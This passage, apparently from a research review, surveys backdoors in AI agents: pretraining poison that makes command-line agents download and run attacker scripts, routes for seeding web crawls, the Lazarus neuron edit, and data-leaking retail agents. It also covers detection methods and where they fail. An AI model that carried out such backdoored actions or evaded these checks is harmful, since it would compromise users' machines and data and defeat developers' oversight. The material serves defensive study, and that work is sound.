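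Some of the roughly ninefold difference in effectiveness between ordinary and rare triggers may come from the requests used to test them. The path requests ask the agent to set something up, and one mentions a remote setup script, so a command that downloads and runs a script is close to what the user wants. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues deliberately left out requests to download or install anything, so the attacker's command is unrelated to the task.

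The trigger-free versions cover only the rare-string requests, so the results don't show how often the path backdoor would appear if a user made the same setup request with another company's name in the path. The path backdoor did work about equally well on paths that were in the poison and paths that were not (92.2% and 92.0% at 4B after fine-tuning), so the agents had not simply memorised a list of paths.

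### Larger models learned it better

The success rate rose with model size for both triggers. All three sizes were trained on the same text, so the amount of poison can't explain the trend. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training, and they expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. That prediction rests on only three model sizes, the largest of them 4B parameters.

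The rates behind these averages also varied widely between training runs. For the 1.7B models with the path trigger, the three runs ended between 24.4% and 83.5%. For the 4B models with the rare string, they ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The 4B models with the path trigger were the most consistent, with every run between 87.9% and 96.7%.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They poisoned models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another. At the highest poisoning rate, 0.1%, the preference was about equally strong in all sizes after pretraining. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest under 15%.

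The two results needn't conflict. A preference between companies has no trigger and can affect any comparison, so ordinary chat training may counteract it directly. A backdoor's trigger almost never appears in clean examples, so later training has little opportunity to correct the triggered behaviour. The two studies also trained different models on different data, and neither tested this explanation. It isn't yet safe to conclude that larger models retain every kind of pretraining poison better.

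### Why a stated rule lasted better than a dialogue

The poisoned dialogues hardly worked, although one might expect imitation to be the more effective way to plant an action, since they show exactly what the agent should do. The table shows results for the 4B models over the course of training, using the any-of-32 measure.

| After | Stated rule, file path | Stated rule, rare string | Dialogue, file path | Dialogue, rare string |
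|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 13.8% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% | 3.2% | 0.0% |

When the poisoned text stated the backdoor's rule, clean fine-tuning made the backdoor far more visible. Hu and colleagues explain that a model fresh from pretraining doesn't yet know the format of the test's requests. Fine-tuning teaches it to answer requests with commands, and it can then act on the rule it has read about. The two later training stages had little effect. None of this training was meant to remove a backdoor, and deliberate removal would be a harder test.

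Hu and colleagues explain the difference between the designs by distinguishing a response pattern from a belief. A poisoned dialogue trains the model to give a certain reply in a certain kind of conversation. Clean fine-tuning may overwrite this pattern because it contains many thousands of conversations with other replies. A stated rule instead trains the model to treat it as a fact that the trigger calls for a particular command. Clean examples of command-line use don't contradict this supposed fact, so the agent can still draw on it later, in a format that the attacker never saw.

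The idea comes from earlier work on synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers gave a model new beliefs by training it on many invented documents written as if a false claim were true. The idea is also consistent with the backdoor working on unfamiliar requests and paths.

The experiment doesn't directly test this account. The dialogue backdoor hardly appeared at any stage, so it is unclear from the scores whether clean training overwrote it or the models never learned it properly. The stated rules also came in 50 writing styles and the dialogues in 20, and variety alone might help an association carry over to new settings.

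Removing the conversation format alone does not seem to be enough to make poison last through fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues compared poison written as labelled exchanges between a user and an assistant with the same questions and answers without labels. In their largest model, the labelled version still had a small effect after fine-tuning, while the unlabelled version had none. Their unlabelled text still showed a question and an answer and did not state a general rule, which makes it somewhat more likely that the rule itself matters in Hu and colleagues' results.

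Poisoned dialogues work much better in fine-tuning than in pretraining. They worked on the retail agent of Boisvert and colleagues, where the poisoned records had the same format as the clean ones and no later training followed. An attacker who can reach only the pretraining text has neither advantage.

### How little poison is enough?

At 0.1%, the poison with stated rules amounts to roughly 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, but they could do only one training run for each setting. The table gives the any-of-32 rates of the finished agents. A dash means they did not report that combination.

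| Model | Pretraining text | Poisoned documents | Rare string | File path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.6% | – |
| 1.7B | 40 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion tokens | 2,500 | – | 0.0% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion tokens | 50,000 | 20.8% | – |
| 4B | 100 billion tokens | 250 | – | 0.0% |
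| 4B | 100 billion tokens | 2,500 | 1.4% | – |
| 4B | 100 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.8% | – |

The 4B model with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of its training text, still gave the attacker's command in at least one reply to 14 of the 1,000 requests (1.4%) that contained the rare string. Counted by single replies, the rate was 0.07%. The model never gave the command when the string was absent, so the backdoor had survived, though weakly. The model with 20 times as much poison gave the command slightly less often, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance.

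Chance may also explain why the 1.7B model with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8%, while the 1.7B models with ten times as many averaged 4.0% and never exceeded 9.4%. The higher-scoring model was also trained on a smaller amount of clean text, but one run can't show whether that raised its score. With differences this large, single runs can show that a backdoor sometimes survives at a low rate, but not how much poison an attacker needs.

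These results don't show that a near-constant number of documents is enough for an agent. All five runs with 250 documents ended at zero, although 250 had been enough for gibberish. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while those of Hu and colleagues averaged about 200. Measured in tokens, the run with 2,500 short documents contained about as much poison as the 250 long ones. The remaining gap could come from the more demanding payload or from the clean training that followed.

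The path trigger was by far the more effective at 0.1%, but there are no results for it on the 4B model between 250 documents and the full 500,000, so its threshold could lie anywhere in that range.

### A fixed command and a changeable script

The backdoor's payload is a fixed action, which Hu and colleagues name as a limit of their study. They don't show that an attacker could use pretraining poison to plant commands that adapt to what the agent finds on a computer, or triggers that depend on a combination of circumstances rather than a string. They worry most about a coding agent that adds subtle security flaws to each project it works on. That agent would have to understand the project and choose a flaw that fits, so memorising a string would not be enough.

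Being able to change the script makes the attack more flexible but doesn't give the agent a new goal, because the attacker decides what the script does and the user's computer runs it. As with the agents that leaked data, no test showed whether the agent would try another way if its command failed.

The distinction matters little to a victim, because a downloaded script can do whatever the agent's permissions allow, including copying or deleting files. The attacker can also check what kind of machine has contacted the server before deciding what to run. An attacker who can run any program on a machine may not need the agent to have goals of its own.

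The setup requests are somewhat closer to redirection. A user who asks for a remote setup script gets the attacker's script, much as users of Yang and colleagues' shopping agent got the attacker's brand. But the command-line agent only has to recall one address, while the shopping agent had to search, compare and buy.

### Getting the poison into a web crawl

Hu and colleagues put their documents directly into the training text. A real attacker would have to publish them and hope they reach a developer's dataset. Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which developers then filter.

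Graf and colleagues studied comment sections as a way to get poisoned text into pretraining data. Commenters can add text to pages they don't own, and software can post comments in large numbers. The researchers divided a successful attack into three steps and estimated the chance of each, using real pages from Common Crawl and the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the comments into saved copies of the pages.

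| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment remains when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page then passes the filters for rules, language and quality | 5.5% |

Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

That is twice the share of Dolma 3's documents that come from Wikipedia (0.067%), the source earlier studies focused on. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which have no comment section. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

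The estimate is probably too high for a casual attacker. In the researchers' breakdown of comment systems, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Sites also block or delete spam, which saved copies can't show. But an attacker who chose suitable sites could do better than one who tried pages at random.

The test comments were also far shorter than the documents in either backdoor study, averaging 37.5 words, so it is unclear whether 250 pages with one poisoned comment each would plant even a gibberish backdoor. At the same success rate, an attacker would have to try about 380 million pages to match the 500,000 documents behind the 92.7% result, and would have to fit the rule into a comment. Matching the 2,500 documents of the low-dose run would take about 1.9 million attempts, and the backdoor in that run hardly ever fired.

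Besides posting comments, an attacker can publish text in bulk on its own websites. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit that found material from the Pravda network in Common Crawl. The network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda, and DFRLab's researchers think that influencing language models is almost certainly one of its aims. The propaganda isn't a backdoor, because it involves no trigger, but it shows that an organised group can get mass-produced text into the archive. Developers' filters could still remove that text before a model is trained on it.

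Advertisements turned out not to be a workable way to poison pretraining text. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text written by advertisers, because browsers load advertisements separately from the page.

### Would filters catch it?

Developers already filter web text heavily, but mostly for quality. The filters removed 94.5% of the pages where a poisoned comment survived extraction. They also removed 92.8% of the same pages with their original comments, so they were mainly rejecting pages for poor quality, not for the poison. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the rest of a page, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post.

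Hu and colleagues expect filters to struggle with their poison. Stated rules look like ordinary technical writing and have no conversation format to search for, and the path trigger adds no strange characters. Because the attacker may need so few documents, a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. The researchers added the poison after FineWeb's filters had run, so they didn't test whether it would get through.

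The poison also has a weakness that a filter could use. The agent memorises the attacker's address only if it appears in many documents, and it would be odd for thousands of supposedly unrelated manuals and forum posts to tell the reader to run a script from the same little-known site. A filter that checks each document separately would miss this pattern, but one that compares commands and addresses across the whole dataset might catch it. The pattern would still be present, though fainter, with 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens.

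Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which can remove some kinds of poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents and a nonsense trigger word in 6.7%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would probably remove most rare-string triggers, but a rule about an ordinary file path might survive as a normal technical detail. The address would also have to survive unchanged, and nobody has tested whether both would.

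A filter that looks for a trigger and a payload in the same document would miss a different attack altogether. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, taught models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither ever appeared in the training text. Every piece of training text pushes a model's weights in some direction. The researchers calculated the direction that would teach the secret pair, and then searched for other text that pushes the weights in nearly the same direction. In symbols, they looked for poison text p that makes

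cos(g(secret pair), g(p))

as large as possible, where g is the push that a text gives to the weights and the cosine is 1 when two pushes point the same way.

The poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether a model had learned the secret by checking if each token of the response was among the model's top predictions. A random token would be in the top 20 about once in 2,500 times. For their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the probability of getting the observed matches by chance was about 1 in 10⁵⁵. They intended the method for dataset owners who want to prove that someone trained on their data, but they point out that an attacker could use it to plant harmful behaviour.

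The method is still far from planting a command in an agent. The secret responses were at most ten random tokens long, and Bouaziz and colleagues left the effect of later training to future work. The attacker also has to know how the model splits text into tokens, unlike the attacker in Hu and colleagues' work. The poison is a jumble of unrelated words, and an ordinary quality filter rejected all of it. Poison that reads like normal text has to state the rule openly instead of hiding it as this poison does.

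## Tampered checkpoints of coding agents, and what inspection can find

Many people who run an agent never handle its training text. They download a checkpoint, the file that stores a trained model's weights, from a public hub such as Hugging Face and connect the model to a terminal. The checkpoint is often someone else's modified version of the original release, perhaps trained further, compressed to run on cheaper hardware, or merged with another model. Whoever modified it could have added a backdoor.

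The security company *JFrog* found model files on public hubs that ran harmful code when loaded, and hubs responded with safer file formats and scanners. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that these tools only check what happens while the file loads. They don't detect a backdoor in the weights, because it consists of ordinary numbers.

### Poisoned post-training

A coding agent learns most of its working habits in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe how an attacker can use a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint at this stage to make the agent run the attacker's code. A developer can search a dataset for bad records, but someone who downloads a checkpoint usually has only the weights.

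Syros and colleagues' attack on coding agents uses both stages of post-training. They first fine-tuned the model on a dataset built from about 2,400 programming tasks that a teacher model had solved correctly in the coding program Claude Code. They then used reinforcement learning on only 100 to 200 tasks, half of them from a harder collection whose tasks take more steps. Honest developers use the same two methods, so the attack probably changes the weights in much the same way as honest training does. Syros and colleagues tested the attack in three agent programs (Claude Code, Codex and Pi) and judged its stealth by comparing the poisoned model with a clean one on two coding benchmarks.

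### A neuron that writes one token

An attacker who can alter the checkpoint doesn't need to train the whole model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) made agents issue a fixed command by changing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, a method they call Lazarus. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, came up with the central idea in February 2026.

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose the next token, it passes a long list of numbers, h, through a stack of layers. The last layer contains thousands of neurons, and each can add something to the result just before the model picks a token. Neuron n has three lists of weights: g, u and d. Its activation is

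aₙ(h) = silu(gₙ · h) × (uₙ · h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and it adds aₙ(h) × dₙ to the result. The dot product gₙ · h is positive when h points in roughly the same direction as gₙ, and negative when it points the other way.

The silu function works as a gate. For example, silu(8) is almost exactly 8, while silu(−8) is about −0.003. The neuron therefore adds almost nothing when gₙ · h is strongly negative, but when gₙ · h is strongly positive, it can push the result far enough in the direction dₙ to make one particular token the most likely.

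Models have many neurons that hardly matter in normal use. When Zeng and colleagues switched off 128 neurons in the last layer of two models, on average no more than about 2% of the next-token probability shifted between tokens. Lazarus takes over a few of these dormant neurons. Each neuron's gate opens only when the trigger is somewhere in the agent's context and the model has already written the preceding part of the attacker's command. The first neuron makes the model output the first token, which helps open the next neuron's gate, and so on. A seven-token command therefore needs about seven neurons, and all other weights stay unchanged.

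The trigger can be a phrase in the user's request or something the agent reads later, such as a server name in a tool's output. The gate can respond to it because h already contains information about the earlier text. Zeng and colleagues checked this with simple classifiers that used only h and could usually detect whether a trigger had appeared. The classifiers also did better than chance on sessions cut off just before the trigger. They were therefore partly detecting the kind of task, and a gate could respond to the same information.

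### How often the command came out

The table gives results for triggers that appear during the task. To compute the new weights, the attacker needs some example sessions with the trigger and some without it. Attack success is the share of new triggered sessions in which the model's predicted tokens contain the attacker's whole command. The command used here is harmless and prints a marker.

| Model | Neurons changed | Example sessions | Attack success rate |
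|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

Only seven of the 23 sessions contained the trigger. On Nemotron, that was enough for the attack to succeed at least 98.8% of the time, whether the trigger was in the request or appeared later. The extra examples mainly kept Nemotron's normal predictions closer to those of the original model, while on Qwen they made the attack much more reliable. None of the edited models in the table produced the command in test sessions without the trigger.

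These tests used recordings, so the models weren't acting on their own. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), Nemotron also produced the command in about 99% of triggered sessions when it wrote freely. In one setup, it did so in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. In a separate demonstration, an edited Nemotron was asked to repair a web server. It worked normally for three turns, hit a connection error, and then downloaded and ran a script with full administrator rights inside its test container.

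The attack became less reliable when the attacker had to allow for different agent programs, because each program only runs commands written in the format it expects. Zeng and colleagues fitted one edit of Qwen to examples in 15 formats and tested it with three programs. The model predicted the exact command in 75% and 26% of triggered sessions with the two programs whose formats were among the 15, and in 40% with the third, whose format was not. The attackers who poisoned pretraining text had the same difficulty with conversation formats.

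A user running ordinary tests would have little reason to suspect tampering. The clean Qwen model completed 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and each of two edited versions completed 37. With one attempt per task, a gap of four tasks could easily be chance. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the edited models' single-try scores were zero to about four percentage points lower than the clean model's.

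### Tampering, not poisoning

Lazarus tampers with a model's weights rather than poisoning its training data, so a developer could screen every training document and still deploy an edited model. The attacker needs a chance to change the stored file, which the publisher of a modified model or an employee with access to the weights would have. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, lists compromised accounts, development pipelines and storage systems as other routes. Companies that train their own models are therefore exposed too.

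How a backdoor was inserted still matters for detection, even though the two kinds can behave alike. The command-line agents of Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor came from pretraining text, also work normally until a trigger makes them issue a fixed command, so an observer could not tell from behavior alone which attack was used. But Lazarus makes a large change in a few places inside the model, while training on poisoned data can spread a change over the whole network. An inspection method that is good at finding one kind of change can be useless for finding the other.

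Microsoft has seen no attackers using Lazarus, according to The Hacker News and Pogorelec. The nearest public precedent that Zeng and colleagues mention was also a demonstration. In 2023, Mithril Security edited the model GPT-J-6B to state one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still scored normally on standard benchmarks. The lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring, since a backdoor that passes ordinary tests could go unnoticed until someone investigates the damage it causes.

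### Looking for the edit without the original

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes the edits as detectable by advanced AI agents. To test this, Zeng and colleagues collected 114 edited versions of three models and 103 unedited checkpoints from public sources. They gave each checkpoint to two AI auditors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in separate sessions of up to two hours. The auditors could examine the weights and run the model, but had no clean copy to compare it with and no hint about where an edit might be.

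| Auditor | Edited checkpoints judged edited | Edited checkpoints judged clean | Clean checkpoints judged edited | Clean checkpoints judged clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

In the remaining cases, the auditor reached no decision. An accusation from either model was good evidence, because the two made only three false accusations in total. A clean verdict was much weaker evidence, because Opus declared 47 of the 114 edited checkpoints clean. Astra avoided that mistake only because it never declared any checkpoint clean.

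Zeng and colleagues then turned the auditors' approach into a fast, repeatable test that uses five measurements. Two check whether any neuron in the last layer has unusually large or small weights compared with its neighbours. The other three check for patterns that Lazarus tends to create, such as a neuron whose output points towards a single token. A simple statistical model combines all five into one probability that someone has edited the checkpoint.

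This agent-built detector flagged 32 of 35 held-out edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). Without the three measurements designed around Lazarus, it caught just as many edited checkpoints, but its false-positive rate rose to 32.3%. A defender facing an unfamiliar kind of edit would have no measurements tailored to it. The edited test checkpoints were also variants of the three models used to build the detector, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on other models.

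With only 31 clean checkpoints, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 25%. Even a rate of 9.7% would be a serious problem for a hub. If one in every 1,000 uploaded models had been edited, the detector would raise about 106 false alarms for each edited model it caught. It could still be useful for choosing which models to inspect more closely.

### Comparing a checkpoint with its original

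A defender who has the original weights can subtract them from the suspect ones, which gives zero for every unchanged weight. For the seven-neuron edit of Nemotron, only 21 lists of weights in the last layer would differ, three for each neuron. The defender doesn't need to know what a tampered neuron looks like, and neurons that were already odd in the original cancel out. Pogorelec reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, told Microsoft's readers that reliable detection requires this comparison. The detection rates above all come from inspection without an original, so they don't measure how much the comparison helps.

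If a checkpoint is supposed to be an exact copy, any difference is suspicious. Differences are harder to interpret when the publisher says the model was trained further or compressed, since these legitimate changes can alter nearly every weight. Microsoft's advice relies on the pattern of changes, because fine-tuning usually makes small changes across the model, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few lists of weights. An attacker might try to obscure that pattern by spreading the edit out or training the model further afterwards.

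When poison enters through ordinary training, the resulting weight changes are spread across the model. The retail agent of Boisvert and colleagues, for instance, learned its backdoor during fine-tuning that adjusted all its weights. Comparing that agent with its base model would show many changes, as a customer would expect after fine-tuning, and most of them would come from the unpoisoned records.

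Poisoned pretraining is worse in this respect, because the official release already contains the backdoor and a downloaded copy would match it exactly. Zeng and colleagues point out that a cryptographic signature shows who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it was safe to begin with.

Some researchers therefore try to work out what a set of changes does instead of only measuring its size. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with their base versions and uses two kinds of backdoor as test cases. One makes the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the other makes it answer normally but add a fact or comparison about whales. Because the exact output of the whale backdoor depends on the question, it is closer to a coding agent that adds a different security flaw to each project.

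Fine-tuning can also leave the trigger readable in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a worked example in which the trigger was the label "Quartz ledger:", which the model splits into four tokens. The method used the model's early layers to score all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary, without prior knowledge of the phrase or of whether there was a backdoor. After it discarded punctuation and short fragments, "ledger" ranked first. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word. This is only one success, so it doesn't establish how often the method works.

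### What TrojAI learned about inspection

The TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020, focused on inspecting finished models because many organisations get their models from others and never see the training data. In their final report, Reese and colleagues compare two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and in TrojAI it did best on smaller models when the defender also had a reference set of models to learn from. On large, complex networks, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect statistically. A detector for the Lazarus attack worked on models with up to 31 billion parameters, but Lazarus concentrates its changes in a few neurons of a known layer, and the detector's designers knew the attack.

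Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour. In its simplest form, the defender picks an output y that an attacker might want and searches for an addition t that produces it whatever the rest of the input x is:

find the t that makes the average of P(y | x with t added) as large as possible

If a small patch makes an image classifier label every image a speed-limit sign, the classifier probably has a backdoor. Searching for such triggers takes much more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

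A successful search doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these as they would a planted trigger. A defender may want to fix the weakness in either case, but that evidence alone doesn't justify accusing the supplier.

TrojAI also ran detection rounds on reinforcement-learning agents and built test worlds for them, such as LavaWorld. It found more broadly that a detector that worked for one kind of model often failed on another, and that moving a technique between fields took the teams a lot of work. An agent that walks into lava does so over many steps, each of which may look reasonable, whereas an image classifier's mistake is a single wrong label. The defender of an agent therefore has to search for a trigger whose effect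 appears only after the agent has acted for a while, and may not know what harmful outcome to look for.

The search for a backdoor is even larger in language models, because the trigger and the payload can be almost any text. A trigger may even be an abstract idea or something that happens during a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that these possibilities make traditional detection methods obsolete and too computationally demanding to run on today's largest models.

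### Getting a model to reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to shorten the search. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The researchers give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and it generates a message. They repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model selects words. With 12 backdoored versions of a small Phi-4 model, many of the resulting texts closely matched poisoned training examples, often including the trigger.

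The scanner then collects pieces of text that keep recurring and tests each one as a possible trigger. It puts the candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs:

- The prompt has little connection to the candidate in the model's attention.
- The model becomes unusually certain about what to write next.
- Its output differs greatly from what it writes without the candidate.

The attention part of the score is

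(total attention from prompt tokens to candidate tokens) ÷ (number of pairs of such tokens)

and a low value is suspicious. It suggests that the model is processing the candidate almost separately from the request, which makes sense if the trigger leads to the same output whatever the user asks.

The scanner can work without finding the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tested random parts of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A larger Llama model also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4 models were less sensitive to partial triggers.

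The scanner recovered working triggers in a range of models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports a low false-positive rate. It works best when the payload is a fixed response, as it is for an agent that always issues the same command, and less well when the payload varies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most of six models backdoored to write insecure code. A coding agent that adds a flaw tailored to each project would be similarly hard to scan. Microsoft had not yet tried the scanner on models that process images as well as text, such as vision-language-action models.

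Triggers defined by meaning are also hard to recover, because they may have no recurring phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether simple sampling would reveal a backdoor that responds to obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related, a question about a Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The test examined the idea that models leak their poisoned training data, but did not run the full scanner with its 510 settings.

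A defender who knows the payload may still be unable to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that a defender knows the harmful action and wants to find the circumstances that lead to it, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal state that would produce the action, then tried to interpret those changes. This revealed the trigger in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones.

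The scanner would probably struggle with Lazarus as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor through fine-tuning. An edited model has had no such training, so it may have no poisoned examples to leak. It must also lack the attention sign, since Lazarus changes only neurons in the last layer, after the model has finished calculating attention. For any given text, its attention is identical to the original model's. A defender who doesn't know how the attacker inserted the backdoor would have to use both kinds of inspection.

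### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better inspection can't catch every possible backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier. The company returns a model that works well, but it can change the model's answer to almost any input by altering that input slightly. The researchers proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions, the customer may have no practical way to detect this backdoor.

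Undetectable has an exact meaning here. For every test D that runs in a reasonable time,

| P(D flags a clean model) − P(D flags a backdoored model) |

must be so small that it can be ignored. A test could still flag every model or none, but it could not do meaningfully better than guessing.

One version of the result applies to any classifier, if secure digital signatures exist. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key. Finding an input on which the backdoored and original models differ would require forging a signature, which is believed to be infeasible. This hides the backdoor from a customer who can only run the models, but someone who reads the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

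A stronger version holds even if the customer has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks. One type uses random Fourier features: training draws random weights for the first layer, then adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest company trains on the customer's data as agreed, but draws the "random" weights so that they contain a secret pattern. Distinguishing these weights from truly random ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible. A similar result for a simple network with one layer of random neurons rests on the assumed difficulty of finding a sparse pattern hidden in noisy data.

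The proof assumes an attacker who runs the training and chooses the supposedly random numbers, so it doesn't cover poisoning, where the attacker controls only some of the training examples. The honest developer's training procedure has to learn the backdoor from those examples, which can leave traces such as memorised text and triggers that work even when incomplete. The theorem doesn't guarantee such traces, so it doesn't show that poisoning is detectable either. The proof also concerns classifiers, not agents that act over many steps.

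The supplier of a downloaded checkpoint is in much the same position as the theorem's attacker. Lazarus doesn't use this kind of cryptography, which is one reason inspection can find it. Inspection might not find a more sophisticated supplier's backdoor, although nobody has proved the stronger version for the large language models that run coding agents. Developers who draw their own random weights and run the training themselves rule out the attack in the proof, but they still have to trust their data.

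## Screening training data and checking an agent's actions

Developers who train their own agents can search the training data for poisoned records before using it. Anyone who runs an agent, including one they downloaded, can check its actions. Boisvert and colleagues tested both defences on their backdoored retail and web agents, which send private data to an attacker's server when triggered.

### Screening the training records

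Guardrail models are language models trained to recognise harmful text, and companies mostly use them to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Boisvert and colleagues used four of them to screen training records. Each cell in the table gives the share of poisoned records the model caught, followed by the share of harmless ones it flagged.

| Guardrail model | Direct poisoning, web | Direct poisoning, retail | Environment poisoning, web | Environment poisoning, retail |
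|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

When the attacker had poisoned the records directly, no model caught more than 7.8% of them. Neither the bland notice in these records nor the call that follows it looks harmful by itself. GPT-OSS-Safeguard reached 7.8% only by also flagging more than half of the harmless retail records, because it reacted to the addresses and card numbers that retail conversations normally contain.

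Environment poisoning leaves more to find, because the teacher's record includes the attacker's instructions. AprielGuard caught 69.3% of these records on the web benchmark without a single false alarm. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this still isn't enough, because the number of poisoned records left would be

1,242 × (1 − 0.693) ≈ 381

They print 372 instead of 381, which doesn't affect the argument. Both numbers are above 225, the smallest number of directly poisoned web records that had any effect. But that effect could be small, and the next number with a known result is 454, which gave 99.1% success. The two kinds of record also contain different text. An agent trained on the remaining 381 might therefore leak data nearly always or only occasionally.

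By the same calculation, about 158 of the retail agent's 200 poisoned records would remain after GPT-OSS-Safeguard removed 20.8%. That is well above the 100 that gave 97% success under direct poisoning, but it may be an overestimate. The guardrail often flagged the wrong part of a poisoned conversation, such as a customer's card number, and Boisvert and colleagues counted that as a miss. A developer who dropped every flagged conversation would remove some of these missed ones, but would also lose a great deal of harmless data.

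Both calculations also assume that the developer deletes the flagged records without reading them. AprielGuard would have flagged about 861 web records, all containing much the same message to AI agents. A developer who read a few could search for that message and find the 381 that AprielGuard missed. An attacker could make this harder by varying the wording from page to page. With direct poisoning, the guardrails flag hardly any of the poisoned records, so the developer would have few examples to search from.

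### Watching the directions in which training moved the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, developed a monitor that needs no training records. Like the checkpoint comparisons described earlier, it starts by subtracting the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(original)

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits this difference into separate directions and ranks them by size:

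ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in the model's internal state, and σ measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model along it. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 directions with the largest σ from each of two weight matrices in every layer. They expect the behaviours the model learned in fine-tuning to show up along these directions.

The monitor first runs the model on harmless text, a step called calibration. For every token, it measures how closely the internal state h lines up with each direction,

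cos(h, u) = (h · u) / (|h| |u|)

and records the lowest and highest values. Later, it raises an alarm if any token falls outside the recorded range in any direction. A trigger should cause this by pushing the internal state unusually far along a direction that serves the backdoor.

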